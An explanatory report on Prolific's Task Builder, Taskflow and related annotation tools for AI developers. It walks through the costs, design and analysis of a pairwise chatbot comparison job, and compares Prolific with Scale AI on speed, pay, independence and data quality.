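# Prolific's AI Task Builder and its other annotation tools for AI developers

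## What Prolific built for AI developers, and when

Prolific is a London company, founded in 2014, that recruits and pays people to take part in online research. Customers post studies on its platform. Each study is a unit of work with a reward, a time estimate and rules on who may take part, and the people who complete it are called participants. In December 2024 the company began to offer AI developers a tool that lets participants label, rate and compare data on Prolific's own pages. The tool launched as AI Task Builder and is now called Task Builder.

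### What annotation is for

An annotation is a human judgement attached to a piece of data. It may be a label ("this message is a complaint"), a rating ("four out of five for accuracy") or a pairwise comparison, in which a person reads two outputs from a model and picks the better one. A developer who wants a model to recognise complaints needs a few thousand messages that people have already labelled. The developer trains the model on most of them, then uses the rest to test how often it agrees with the people. Developers can also use ratings to check, before releasing a new version of a system that writes, whether people think its answers are more accurate or safer than the old version's.

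Pairwise comparisons matter most when a question has many acceptable answers, as most questions to a chatbot do. People also tend to find it easier to choose between two answers than to rate each one consistently on a scale. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer collects many such choices and uses them to fit a second model, the reward model, which scores every response. The usual formula puts the probability that a person prefers response A to response B at 1 / (1 + e^(b − a)), where a and b are the two scores, so a one-point lead for A means a 73% chance that a person picks it. The developer adjusts the reward model to make people's actual choices as likely as possible under this formula, then trains the chatbot to write responses that score well. A newer method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains the chatbot directly on the pairs without a reward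 model, but careless choices harm training in both methods.

A managed vendor, such as Scale AI, takes a developer's data, annotates it with its own workforce and returns the result. Prolific also offers a managed service, in which it finds the participants, checks quality and manages the project for a price that depends on the job. Customers who use the platform directly do that work themselves. They set the participants' reward and pay Prolific a fee on top.

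### People by link, and Taskflow

Before Task Builder, Prolific supplied the participants, and the customer built the task in a survey program, an annotation tool or its own website and gave Prolific the web address. Participants followed the link, did the work and usually came back with a completion code to show that they had finished. The answers stayed in the customer's tool.

This link-out model still exists, and its advantage is that customers can show participants anything that runs in a web page. It was the platform's default for a long time. Until March 2026, customers couldn't even save a draft study without entering a link (Sinha, 2026, *What's New*).

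A single link works well for a questionnaire, where everyone answers the same questions, but poorly for a dataset, where the customer wants a few people to work on each row and nobody to work on every row. Prolific addressed this with Taskflow, which it announced on 13 June 2024, almost six months before Task Builder (Zauhy, 2024, *What's New*). The customer splits the dataset into pieces, puts each piece at its own web address, and sets how many participants Taskflow sends to each.

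A customer that wants three people to rate each of 10,000 chatbot answers might build 200 pages of 50 answers and upload a spreadsheet with the 200 links in the first column and the number 3 in the second. Taskflow then opens 600 places. By default, it spreads participants evenly across the links, starting with those nobody has had yet. If a participant gives the work back or runs out of time, or if the customer rejects the submission, the place reopens for another participant. Prolific's *Taskflow* help page says that no participant will get the same link twice. It also warns that after publication, customers can add places to existing links in the web interface but can add new links only through the API (the interface through which a customer's own software controls Prolific).

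Prolific has given inconsistent figures for how large a Taskflow job can be. In April 2025, *What's new* (Sinha, 2025) advertised unlimited links. That December, *Prolific in 2025* (Sinha, 2025) gave a limit of 30,000 tasks per study. The help page gives a limit of 20,000, and customers who need more can contact Prolific. The safe figure for planning is 20,000.

Taskflow also has uses outside AI. In the summer of 2024, Prolific's *What's New* presented it as a way to spread participants evenly across the conditions of a behavioural experiment. AI developers have less reason to use it directly now than at launch, because Task Builder uses it internally to distribute a dataset. They need to set it up by hand only when they keep their own interface, perhaps because participants must talk to a live model or because the data cannot leave the company's servers.

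### Task Builder's releases

Prolific opened early access to AI Task Builder on 3 December 2024 (Sinha 2024, *Introducing AI Task Builder*). It built the tool in response to the complaint that AI teams had to use separate platforms for labelling and feedback, or rely on managed providers that gave them "limited transparency and control". Customers could create a task, recruit participants and collect the answers in one place, through the API or a web interface. The tool handled only text, and Prolific gave customers access gradually.

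On 6 March 2025, *What's new* (Haycraft Mee, 2025) announced early access for all users and three additions. Annotators who ticked a particular option, such as "contains an error", could now be shown a text box asking for an explanation. Customers could put their own identifiers in the data file to keep related rows together. The file size limit rose to 5 GB, which Prolific equated with 500,000 conversation transcripts.

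In September 2025, Prolific's product page, *The fastest way to train and evaluate AI*, still offered "limited spots for early access", free for a limited time, although every customer already had the tool. Task Builder still handled only text in October 2025, when Prolific's help page *What is the AI Task Builder tool?* listed other media as "coming soon". Anyone judging a dataset collected with Task Builder before that autumn can assume that the participants were reading text.

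The release of 13 November 2025 was for customers who run the same job repeatedly. *What's New* (Sinha, 2025) described two ways to duplicate a Batch, Prolific's name for a job in which participants annotate data supplied by the customer. Customers could copy everything to get fresh judgements on the same data, or copy only the instructions and settings to use with a new dataset. The release also added demographic sampling to Batches, so a customer could ask for, say, equal numbers of men and women.

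Prolific added support for other media in stages during 2026. Its May update, *What's New*, announced that participants could submit images, audio and video, but only to customers using the API or the command line. The update is undated, but the events it advertises begin on 12 May. On 4 June, Osbourne (2026) announced in *What's New* that the same feature was available in the web interface.

Prolific then added display options. From July, customers using the API could arrange a Batch page in rows of up to two columns, with an image or a recording on one side and the questions on the other (Osbourne, *What's New*, 2026). On 10 August, a further edition of *What's New* (Osbourne, 2026) announced a video player, tasks that run over several pages, and a side-by-side view for comparisons, in which participants can answer questions about each item before saying which is better overall. The side-by-side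 view was available first through the API and command line, with the web interface to follow "soon". Osbourne had already listed evaluating AI-generated video among the tool's uses in June, but the player that shows a clip next to the questions was not added until August.

The August post is the latest dated announcement of new Task Builder features, but the product has kept changing. In January 2026 the documentation, then titled Prolific's *AI Task Builder*, listed single choice, multiple choice, free text and file upload as the four ways to respond. By late November the same page, now Prolific's *Task Builder*, also listed spoken answers and, for Batches, narration that participants record while watching a video. Prolific's *Create Batch Instructions* gives 1 September 2026 as the end date for an older API call that adds questions to a Batch, which affects customers whose existing scripts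 use it. The call fails on Batches in the newer format, which includes the questions with the page layout, but still works on old ones.

Prolific changed the name from "AI Task Builder" to "Task Builder" in the same period. Osbourne was still using the old name on 10 August 2026, and by late November the documentation used the new one throughout. Prolific may have made the change page by page. The code still uses the old name, so a customer who publishes a Batch through the API has to give its type as AI_TASK_BUILDER_BATCH.

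### AI taskers and Domain Experts

The choice of participants is separate from the choice of tool. By default, a study is open to Prolific's general pool, which the customer can narrow with more than 300 filters, such as age, language or occupation. Prolific also keeps specialist groups for AI work.

Prolific introduced AI taskers in the same March 2025 update that opened Task Builder to everyone. It defines them as participants who have experience that the company has verified, have passed a skill test, or both, in fields that include fact-checking, reasoning, structured writing, and image and video annotation. A participant can therefore qualify without taking a test, but customers can use API filters to select for test scores in language and fact-checking, and for hours of fact-checking experience. Zauhy (2025) announced these filters in *What's New* in July 2025. The group has grown slowly,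 from more than 11,000 in November 2025 to the roughly 13,000 that Osbourne (2026) reported in *What's New* in April 2026.

Domain Experts know a subject, such as medicine, programming, law or a language, and Prolific checks their knowledge with skill tests and credentials. They are useful when a careful reader without that knowledge could not tell a right answer from a wrong one. For example, judging a chatbot's advice on drug doses takes a doctor or a pharmacist, but an AI tasker can judge whether a chatbot's summary of a news story is faithful.

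Prolific advertised more than 54,000 experts in June 2024, more than 3,000 in November 2025 and more than 90,000 in August 2026. The pool is very unlikely to have shrunk and grown that much, so the definition of an expert probably changed. In 2024 the experts had passed identity checks, but Prolific verified their skills only on request. The 2026 figure is for people "individually verified". The groups for which Osbourne gave numbers between June and August, including about 1,500 German speakers and 700 doctors, add up to only around 7,000, but those lists were highlights and left out many groups. A customer who needs forty psychiatrists learns little from the total, and would need to check how many are eligible under the exact filters before planning a study.

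### Collections and Survey Builder

A Batch needs existing data, so a customer who has none uses a Collection instead, in which participants supply material such as photographs of handwriting, speech in a particular accent, or video filmed from the wearer's point of view. Every participant gets the same pages of instructions, so Collections don't use Taskflow. The customer then downloads an archive of the written answers and media files. Customers need Prolific's written approval before launching a study that collects recordings in which someone might be identifiable, according to Prolific's *How to collect images, video, and audio with AI Task Builder Collections*. Collections predate the 2026 media releases, since the January documentation already described them, with participants submitting images by file upload.

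Survey Builder overlaps a good deal with Collections. When Task Builder launched, Survey Builder was a small utility. Prolific's *Setting up a study FAQs*, as they stood in December 2024, limited it to five multiple-choice questions and recommended it for quick polls and screening. By November 2026 it could build surveys of several pages, with free text, file uploads and explanatory text or images between the questions, according to Prolific's *How to create a survey with Survey Builder*. Customers can also reuse one survey in several studies to compare audiences. Prolific has promoted Collections for building surveys in nearly the same words, and gives no clear rule for choosing between them. It makes sense to use Survey Builder when the answers are mostly multiple-choice and text, and a Collection when the main purpose is to gather recordings or images.

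### The command-line tool and the MCP server

The remaining tools change how a customer operates Prolific without changing anything for participants. The command-line tool lets a developer create studies, publish them and fetch results by typing commands or running a script, which suits a team that repeats the same evaluation on every version of a model. In its May 2026 update, Prolific said the tool could do everything the web interface and API could, "with no gaps or workarounds". Two months earlier the documentation had carried a beta warning, and the notes for version 1.1.0, which Prolific (2026) published on 23 July, still describe the program as an experimental proof of concept that may not match the API. That description may be out of date, since the notes' list of commands omits the Task Builder commands that Prolific documents elsewhere. It would still be sensible for a team to run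 a small paid job from end to end before building a release process on the tool.

The MCP server is for customers who want an AI agent to run their studies. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard way of connecting AI models to outside software. With the server, an agent running in Claude or in the code editor Cursor can launch a study and receive the answers as structured data, without anyone writing code against the API. Prolific's *The complete human evaluation stack, now with MCP* suggests uses such as an agent that pauses a software release until people have scored the new model, and one that asks people for a judgement when it is unsure of its own. Prolific announced an updated version of the server in June 2026.

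Waiting time limits both ideas. The median time to the first response was four minutes, according to Osbourne's August update, but an agent that needs two hundred ratings has to wait for the last one. Prolific tells developers to expect responses in hours.

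## Running a labelling or comparison job, step by step

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a candidate replacement for a chatbot gives more helpful answers than the current version. The developer has put the same 600 prompts to both versions and wants three people to compare each pair of answers. In Task Builder, this job is a Batch. The developer uploads the 600 pairs, designs the page participants will see, and divides the pairs into task groups. A participant judges one group per submission. With ten pairs in each group, there are 60 groups. Having three people judge each group takes 180 submissions, which produce 1,800 judgements and cost about $771.

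The developer can work in the web interface or through the API. The web interface needs no code, and its preview button shows the task as a participant would see it. The API takes more effort. Prolific's *Working with Batches* divides the procedure into nine steps, two of which are waiting for Prolific's servers to process the data. The extra effort is worthwhile if the developer wants to repeat the comparison for every new version of the chatbot. Both methods involve nearly the same choices.

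### The dataset

Each row of the file is one datapoint, here a prompt and its two answers. The file can be a CSV or a JSONL file, which has one JSON record per line. A developer using the API first describes the columns in a schema, which gives each one a name and a type. For this job the schema might have five columns:

| Column | Type | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| prompt | text | The user's question |
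| response_a | text | The answer on the left of the screen |
| response_b | text | The answer on the right of the screen |
| pair_id | metadata | The developer's own number for the pair |
| left_model | metadata | The version that wrote the answer on the left |

Participants never see metadata columns, but exports include them, according to Prolific's *Defining a Dataset Schema*. In the web interface, marking a column "Hidden" has the same effect. Hiding the last column matters most, since people who know which answer came from the new version may favour it. Datasets without a schema are riskier because Task Builder displays every column whose name doesn't begin with META_.

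The schema also has a strict setting, which makes Task Builder reject any row that lacks one of the columns. This setting is better for comparisons, because without it a participant may have to compare an answer with a blank space.

Rejected rows don't stop a job. Prolific's *Working with Datasets* gives the example of a 500-row upload that ends with the status "partial" because two rows were rejected, one for a value that was too long and one for a missing required field. The accepted rows are available immediately, so a developer who doesn't check the count can run the whole study without noticing that any are missing. The missing rows may also be unrepresentative. If one version of the chatbot writes longer answers, a length limit will remove the prompts that drew its longest ones.

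### The page and the questions

A page has rows of one or two columns. The developer designs the page once and Task Builder repeats it for every datapoint. Prolific's *Setting up a Batch from a Schema Dataset* has a layout that fits this job almost exactly, with the prompt across the top, the two responses side by side beneath it, and the question at the bottom. The web interface now offers the side-by-side view too, according to Prolific's *How to create and publish a task in Task Builder*. Three responses won't fit side by side, so a developer comparing three would do better to split them into pairs.

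Prolific's sample question is "Which response is more helpful?", with the options "Response A", "Response B" and "Neither". "Neither" could mean that the answers are equally good or that both are bad. "About the same" would be clearer, although people can use it to avoid a hard choice. In *PATS* (2026), a study of AI tutors, 120 teachers recruited through Prolific compared tutoring dialogues. *PATS* offered them "No preference" but discouraged them from using it unless they really couldn't decide. The 600-prompt job will offer only A and B, so three judgements always produce a majority.

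A scale also records how strong a preference is. Before Task Builder existed, Prolific used a separate annotation tool, Argilla, to make its own preference dataset. Participants rated pairs of answers to questions about social situations from 1 (strong preference for A) to 8 (strong preference for B), as Petrova describes in *A detailed guide on using Argilla to create an open source RLHF dataset*. Prolific collected three ratings per pair and averaged them to mark one answer as chosen and the other as rejected. This design never produces a tie, because three whole numbers can't average 4.5, the middle of the scale. In Task Builder, questions with five or more options appear as a dropdown menu by default, according to Prolific's *Instructions*. A developer who copies the design should change that setting, because a scale is easier to use when all its points are visible.

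The other question types include free text, a number with a unit, options with a comment box, file uploads and spoken answers. The web interface also offers star ratings. The most useful addition for this job would be a text box for the reason behind each choice. If writing a reason takes 30 seconds, ten reasons add five minutes to each submission and raise the cost of the job by a third, the same increase as adding a fourth judge for every pair.

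Task Builder catches some layout mistakes before anyone sees the task. If the layout names a column that doesn't exist, or uses the same column twice on a page, the API refuses to create the Batch and lists the position of each faulty item. Prolific's *Configurable Layout (batch_items)* gives the example of a misspelled name, "responze_a", at page 0, row 1, column 0, which is the first column of the second row because counting starts from zero. The check covers only the form of the layout, so if the developer stores the option "Response A" under the value "b" and the other option under "a", every result is reversed and no error appears.

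Introductory pages can hold only text and images, so the developer can't put a comprehension question there. A check question on the main page would appear ten times in each submission. The developer can instead include control pairs in the dataset, where one answer is plainly worse. *PATS* used such pairs to filter out inattentive annotators. They also help detect reversed values, because nearly everyone will appear to prefer the worse answer if the values are reversed.

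### Task groups

The developer next sets the group size, which is the number of tasks per participant, and Task Builder generates the tasks. In the web interface, the developer can't change the group size or the page after saving that number. Through the API, the developer can no longer edit the questions after this step. To fix a mistake found later, the developer duplicates the Batch, corrects the copy and sets that up instead.

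Larger groups save money because fewer participants have to be paid to read the instructions. If reading takes two minutes, 180 submissions of ten pairs each include six paid hours of reading. With one pair per group, there would be 1,800 submissions and 60 hours of reading, which would cost $720 in rewards at $12 an hour. But a careless participant spoils more judgements in a larger group. With ten pairs per group, one such person spoils ten of the 1,800 judgements. With 60 pairs, the number each participant rated in Prolific's own dataset, that person would spoil 60, and each submission would take an hour and a half at the pace assumed here.

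Task Builder fills the groups at random by default. To keep certain rows together, a developer can add a column of the type task_group_id, and Task Builder then ignores the group-size setting. This is how to give every participant exactly one control pair, or to keep several questions about one document with the same reader. Custom grouping has two drawbacks. The reward is fixed per submission, so if the groups are uneven, someone who judges fifteen pairs earns the same as someone who judges five. And if each group covers one topic, the same three people judge everything on that topic, so an apparent difference between topics may only be a difference between people. Random grouping is the better default for the 600 prompts.

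### How many people judge each pair

Task Builder assigns one annotator to each datapoint unless the customer asks for more. With one annotator each, the developer gets 600 answers but can't tell clear preferences from arbitrary choices. A second annotator can reveal disagreement but can't settle it, whereas three annotators always give a majority on a question with two options. Both *PATS* and Prolific's own dataset used at least three.

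The developer can raise this number after publication but not lower it, so it makes sense to start low. However, an increase applies to the whole Batch, and extra judgements are most useful on the pairs people disagreed on. Suppose the judges split two to one on 150 of the 600 pairs. Going from three judges to five on every pair would cost another $514.29. The developer could instead copy the Batch's settings to a new dataset of just those 150 pairs, ask for two judges per pair and exclude everyone who took part in the first round. This would need 15 groups and 30 submissions, and would cost $128.57. The developer should calculate agreement from the first round only, since the second contains only the difficult cases.

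### Participants, including quota and representative samples

A Batch needs a study before anyone can work on it. The study sets the reward, the time estimate and who can take part. These are the same for every participant, according to Prolific's *Get Started*. If 100 of the prompts ask for medical advice, they belong in a separate Batch with its own study, which pays more and is open only to doctors. For ordinary questions, the developer might accept anyone fluent in English, or only AI taskers.

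The developer can also control the mix of participants. A quota sample sets the shares directly, for example 30% from Spain and 70% from France. A representative sample matches the UK or US population on age, sex and either ethnicity or political affiliation. Prolific's *AI Task Builder FAQs* still describe both as incompatible with the tool, but that page is undated and probably older than the November 2025 update in which Sinha announced support for both. Before spending anything, the developer can check the study setup screen to see whether the two options are available.

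Prolific requires at least 300 participants for a representative sample, and this job has only 180 submissions. Cutting the groups to six pairs would give 100 groups and 300 submissions. At nine minutes and $1.80 each, the rewards would still come to $540, but more people would have to read the instructions. The study would also have to limit each participant to one submission, because Task Builder prevents people from getting the same group twice but can still give them a different one. Since only three people would judge each pair, the sample could represent the population's preference between the two versions over all 600 prompts, but not its opinion of any one answer.

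### What the job costs

Prolific's *What is your pricing?* sets a minimum reward of $8 (£6) an hour and recommends at least $12 (£9). At $12 an hour, a 15-minute submission pays $3, so 180 submissions cost $540. Companies pay a 42.857% fee on top, here $231.43, for a total of $771.43, or $1.29 per pair. Universities and non-profits pay a 33.3% fee, for a total of $720. VAT, where it applies, is charged only on the fee. Pre-set filters and representative samples cost nothing extra, and customers don't pay for participants who give the work back or run out of time.

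The fee is three-sevenths of the rewards, so the total bill is the rewards divided by 0.7. The table shows how individual choices change the bill.

| Design | Submissions | Rewards | Total for a company |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 180 | $540 | $771.43 |
| Minimum pay, $8 an hour | 180 | $360 | $514.29 |
| One judge per pair | 60 | $180 | $257.14 |
| Five judges per pair | 300 | $900 | $1,285.71 |
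| One control pair added to each group (16.5 minutes) | 180 | $594 | $848.57 |
| A written reason for each choice (20 minutes) | 180 | $720 | $1,028.57 |

All of these totals depend on the time estimate. Fifteen minutes for ten comparisons allows 90 seconds each, enough to read about 360 words at 240 words a minute. Two 300-word answers would take two and a half minutes to read, so a submission of ten comparisons would take 25 minutes. A $3 reward would then work out at $7.20 an hour, below the minimum. Prolific calculates hourly pay from the median completion time and asks the customer to make up the difference, here about $60 in rewards across the job. It may temporarily freeze the account of a customer who doesn't respond.

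A pilot of 30 randomly chosen pairs is a cheap way to find out. It makes three groups and nine submissions, and costs $38.57. If it goes well, the developer can add the other 570 pairs to the same dataset and "sync" the Batch, which creates tasks for the new rows and keeps the pilot's judgements. Syncing works only for datasets with a schema. The developer should also turn on the setting that adds places to the study as the Batch grows, or there will be no one to do the new tasks. If the account balance is too low for the new places, Task Builder skips the increase and doesn't try again, according to Prolific's *Syncing a batch*, but the customer gets an email.

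### Which answer comes first

People may favour an answer because of its position. Suppose that when two answers are equally good, 55% of people choose the one on the left. If the new version is always on the left, it will be chosen 55% of the time even if it is only as good as the old one. Hiring more judges won't correct this bias, but it will make the result look more precise.

Prolific's documentation for layouts, questions and datasets lists no setting that swaps the two responses, so the developer has to swap them before uploading. The simplest method is to put the new version's answer in response_a for 300 of the 600 rows, chosen at random, and in response_b for the other 300. The left_model column records which version is on the left. In the example above, the new version would then win 55% of the comparisons in one half and 45% in the other, which averages out to 50%. The names response_a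 and response_b should always refer to positions on the screen, because a developer who uses them for versions of the chatbot will eventually confuse version with position.

Recording the order also lets the developer measure the bias. *DIAL* (2026), a paper on correcting position bias in AI judges, notes that models of paired comparisons can include display order as a variable. Adding a bonus c for the left-hand position changes the reward-model formula for the chance that a person prefers A to 1 / (1 + e^(b − a − c)) when A is on the left, and 1 / (1 + e^(b − a + c)) when A is on the right, where a and b are again the two answers' scores. A c of 0.2 corresponds to the 55% in the example. If every row had the same version on the left, no analysis could separate c from a real difference in quality.

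The bias may be small. In the human preference data behind *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026), people chose the second response almost exactly 50% of the time. The three AI models that judged the same pairs all favoured the second response, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose it more than 60% of the time. Swapping half the rows still has no downside, and it is especially useful if the developer plans to compare people's choices with an AI judge's.

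When the order is swapped by row, all three judges of a given pair still see the same order. This hardly matters for deciding which version is better overall, but it matters more if the developer will train a model on the individual choices. In that case, the developer can run a second Batch with every pair reversed and new participants. Using two judges for each order takes 240 submissions and costs $1,028.57, but the four judges of a pair can then split evenly.

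### From the export to a result

Task Builder returns the results as a CSV report and an archive. The CSV report is the original file with columns of answers added. The archive, which Prolific's *Exporting Batch Data* describes, holds the same answers arranged once by submission and once by task. The by-task file groups all three judgements of a pair, which is convenient for measuring agreement. Prolific's sample archive records contain task and participant identifiers but none of the customer's own columns, so the CSV is the safer place to look for left_model. Demographic data comes in a separate file.

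The developer still has to work out who won and how far the judges agreed. Take four pairs:

| Pair | Version on the left | Judges' choices | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | New | left, left, left | New, 3–0 |
| 2 | Old | left, left, right | Old, 2–1 |
| 3 | New | right, right, right | Old, 3–0 |
| 4 | Old | left, right, right | New, 2–1 |

Three judges form three pairs of judges. All three pairs agree when the vote is unanimous, and only one agrees when it splits two to one. The average agreement over the four comparisons is therefore (1 + 1/3 + 1 + 1/3) / 4, or 67%. Some of that agreement is luck, because each version received six of the twelve votes, and two people choosing at random would agree half the time. Fleiss' kappa, a standard measure, divides the judges' improvement over chance by the largest improvement possible: (0.67 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or about 0.33. A kappa of 1 would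 mean perfect agreement, and 0 would mean no more agreement than expected by chance.

A majority on its own is weak evidence. If all three judges chose at random, every one of the 600 pairs would still have a winner, and about 150 would be unanimous. The developer also needs a margin of error for the overall result, which should be based on the 600 prompts because three judgements of the same pair aren't independent. If the new version wins on 330 prompts, or 55%, the 95% interval runs from about 51% to 59%.

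Low agreement can mean that the question was vague, that the answers were nearly equal, or that people want different things from a chatbot. It can also come from a few careless participants, whom the by-submission file helps to find. Each person shares ten pairs with two others, so someone outvoted on eight or nine stands out, and their completion time and control pair are worth checking. Being outvoted isn't enough reason to refuse payment, because Prolific's grounds for rejecting a submission are things like exceptional speed and plainly low effort, and on a question of taste the person may simply have a different opinion.

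## Choosing between Prolific and a managed vendor such as Scale AI

The developer comparing two chatbots could instead hand the whole job to a managed vendor such as Scale AI, which is among the best known. Scale started in California in 2016 by labelling images for self-driving cars and now also annotates text, audio and video. Since 2024, Prolific has argued that AI teams should choose it over Scale and similar companies.

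### Prolific's sales case

In September 2024, *5 alternatives to Surge AI* (Fehler, 2024) criticised Surge AI, a managed vendor, for disclosing little about its workers or their pay, asking for large orders upfront and sometimes returning data late. The following month, *5 alternatives to Scale AI for data labeling* (Fehler, 2024) criticised Scale for low pay in developing countries, high prices, a complicated platform and a workforce that customers couldn't select from. It also described Scale as useful mainly for basic work, such as identifying objects in photos.

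These are sales articles, and they don't always agree. The September article says Surge's workers do mostly simple, low-value jobs, while the October one recommends Surge for rich, detailed responses. The September article also puts Prolific's own pool at "over 300,000" people, and the October one puts it at "more than 200,000".

Sinha used the complaint about managed providers to promote Task Builder at its launch in December 2024, promising data in "hours, not weeks". Independence became a selling point after Meta bought 49% of Scale in June 2025. Prolific's *Alternatives to Scale*, a buyer's guide published after the deal, called Scale's operations a "black box" and listed Prolific first among five alternatives. Jemma White, Prolific's chief operating officer, made much the same case to the research firm Sacra in an interview recorded by Asplund, *Jemma White, COO of Prolific, on why humans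 ensure AI safety*. It is undated, but White counted just over 5,000 AI taskers, which puts it before November 2025, when Prolific had more than 11,000.

Neither the guide nor the interview names Task Builder. Both promote Prolific's participants, speed and API access, which a customer can also get by sending participants to its own annotation program. The reasons to recruit people through Prolific are therefore largely separate from the reasons to use its annotation tool.

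### Speed

White said that customers can launch a study and have data in minutes, whereas managed services often take weeks or months. Part of the difference is that customers who use the platform directly don't have to negotiate a scope or contract. But White's comparison is between Prolific's self-service and other companies' managed services. Scale AI also has a self-service product, Rapid, which it advertised as delivering labels in as little as one hour. Even Fehler conceded that Rapid could deliver large amounts of data within a few hours.

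There is little outside evidence on speed. Prolific's *Methodological Justification Pack*, a collection of evidence for researchers to cite, includes a 2022 preprint by Tang, Birrell and Lerner. In that study, a representative sample on Prolific took 49 hours to recruit, while the other samples took 2 to 2.5 hours. The study timed surveys and didn't include Scale. Prolific is probably faster for a small first job, where weeks of negotiation would take longer than the work, but this matters much less for a job that will run for a year.

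### Who does the work

Prolific's strongest claim is the control it gives customers over who does the work. Customers set the pay, choose participants by filter and receive a participant identifier with every submission, so they can trace bad answers to particular people and invite good annotators back. Scale AI's customers also seem able to choose workers by language. Its *Rapid FAQ* lists prices by language and fluency, with expert English at seven times the price of basic English and the top level of German at twenty times. This appears to contradict Fehler on language, who wrote in 2024 that Scale's customers couldn't select workers by language, skills or demographics. Customers can also bring their own annotators to another Scale product, Studio, and monitor each one's performance.

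Scale also disputes that its work is basic. Jason Droege, its interim chief executive from June 2025 to August 2026, said that roughly 15% of its contributors had PhDs and around 60% had at least a bachelor's degree, according to TBPN Digest (2025). But these figures cover hundreds of thousands of people, so a customer can't use them to tell who rated its own data. A buyer who needs to know can ask for annotator identifiers, countries and qualifications in the contract. The same applies to Prolific's managed service, in which Prolific picks the participants.

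### Starting budgets

To show that Scale is expensive, Fehler cited an average contract of $93,000, reported by the software information site Vendr, and a Reddit user's impression that Scale mostly takes projects worth $100,000 or more. The average contract would pay for about 120 jobs like the $771 comparison of 600 pairs. However, an average doesn't show how small a contract Scale will accept, and one Reddit comment is weak evidence.

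According to Sacra, Scale sells enterprise contracts with annual commitments and a pay-as-you-go plan with no minimum, which charges 2 cents per image and 6 cents per annotation. Scale's Rapid also lets a customer's own staff do the labelling, with 200 free units a month and a charge of 5 cents for each extra unit. These offers may be out of date, because the Rapid documentation, still online in July 2026, lists a price change for "October 10th" without giving a year. Prolific is probably right that a managed project at Scale needs a large budget, but a small customer should ask whether Rapid is still open before ruling Scale out.

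### Pay

Prolific enforces the same minimum reward of £6 an hour wherever a participant lives. This helps people in low-wage countries, but it is well below the legal minimum for employees in Britain. Fehler reported criticism of pay at Remotasks and Outlier, the subsidiaries through which Scale recruits workers, but gave no rates to compare. Scale addressed its main statement after the Meta deal to contributors as well as customers, but didn't mention pay in it. A buyer who cares about pay can ask any vendor for median hourly earnings, counting time spent on training and rejected work.

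### Independence from AI labs

Meta paid $14.3 billion for its non-voting stake in Scale and hired Scale's founder and chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead its AI work. This worried Meta's competitors because the prompts and instructions a lab sends to annotators can reveal what it is trying to teach its next model. Early reports of their reaction conflicted. *Meta Befriends Scale AI* reported that Google and OpenAI would look for other providers, but Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's finance chief said the company would keep working with Scale. White said that many customers had stepped back from Scale and that some of their work had come to Prolific, but named none of them and gave no figures.

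In response, Scale promised that Meta would get no access to Scale's internal systems or to customers' confidential data (Lennon and Levinson, 2025, *What Meta's Investment Means for Our Customers, Partners, and Contributors*). Wang would stay on the board but take no part in daily operations, and Scale's conflict-of-interest rules included recusal. Droege called Scale "unequivocally, an independent company" in a letter to customers, and told Bloomberg that Meta had no preferential access to anything (*Scale AI CEO Stresses Startup's Independence After Meta Deal*, 2025). Scale also pointed to outside security certifications, which are useful evidence that it protects data but can't remove a conflict of interest. Wang now chairs Scale's board while serving as Meta's chief AI officer (Estrada, 2026, *Meta-backed Scale AI hires former Spotify CFO Paul Vogel*).

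Despite the Meta deal, Scale's revenue rose from $870 million in 2024 to just under $1 billion in 2025, according to Forbes' *Inside Scale AI’s Business After Meta’s Bombshell $14 Billion Deal* (2026), although Droege had shifted investment from labelling to AI applications for businesses and governments. In July 2026, Scale expected applications to overtake its data business within 18 months, according to Axios' *Scale AI taps former Google Cloud executive as new CEO* (2026). Scale AI (2026) said at the time that it still supplied data to many of the major labs. Faisal's *Meta-backed Scale AI Cuts Dozens of Frontier Data Jobs in Fresh Restructuring* (2026) reports that in December Scale cut dozens of jobs from the team that does this work, whose clients include OpenAI and Google. A spokesperson said that Scale was still investing in that business.

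A lab that competes with Meta has good reason to prefer another supplier. For a hospital or a bank, Scale's change of direction may matter more than its ownership, so it is worth asking who will run the project and whether that team's future is secure. Sacra lists Prolific's investors as Partech and Oxford Science Enterprises, neither of which is an AI lab. AI labs are among Prolific's most important customers, though, and White called them a key driver of its growth in AI research.

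### Data quality

Most of the outside evidence for Prolific's quality comes from surveys. In the best-known comparison in its evidence pack, Douglas, Ewell and Brauer (2023) found that each respondent who gave high-quality data cost $1.90 on Prolific, $2.00 on CloudResearch, $4.36 on Amazon Mechanical Turk and $8.17 on Qualtrics. The pack also includes a favourable 2022 study and acknowledges that four of its five authors had ties to Prolific. None of the studies in the pack includes Scale or Surge. People who pay attention in surveys probably make better annotators, but some tasks, such as recognising a wrong drug dose, require specialist knowledge.

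White also said that Meta's investment in Scale had been less successful than expected because of poor data quality. White offered no evidence for this and works for a competitor.

### Authenticity checks

Prolific has two automated checks for answers that may not be a person's own work. The LLM check looks for signs that a participant used a chatbot to write a free-text answer, such as pasting text or switching tabs, and the bot check looks for signs that software completed the whole study. According to Prolific's *What are authenticity checks?*, both are on by default in Task Builder but unavailable for Taskflow studies, which split a dataset among the customer's own web pages.

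Prolific advertises 98.7% precision for the LLM check, which is available in Task Builder and other tools (Laad, 2025, *What's New*). Precision is the share of flagged answers that were AI-written, so it doesn't count the AI-written answers that the check misses. According to the evidence pack, recall is 78.9%, meaning the check misses about one in five AI-written answers, and overall accuracy is 88.4%. Banks (2025), in *Balancing transparency and security in authenticity detection*, called the 98.7% figure "accuracy", which overstates the check's performance.

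Precision also depends on how common AI-written answers are. They must have made up about half of Prolific's test, because the tool missed a fifth of them and made almost no other errors, yet its overall accuracy was 88.4%. Real studies should contain a far smaller share. The table applies the published recall and false-positive rate (0.6%) to 1,000 answers.

| AI-written answers | Correct flags | False flags | Precision |
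|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 395 | 3 | 99% |
| 100 | 79 | 5 | 94% |
| 10 | 8 | 6 | 57% |

Prolific estimates that fewer than 1% of its participants' answers are AI-assisted, so the bottom row is the most realistic, though it may still overstate the share of flags that are correct. The published precision, recall and accuracy imply a false-positive rate of about 1.1%, at which only about 41% of the flags in that row would be correct. A flag is a good reason to read an answer closely, but it isn't proof of cheating. The Reuters Institute reports a similar concern about Pangram, a detector of AI-written text that may be reliable across thousands of articles but still wrongly flag an individual writer's work.

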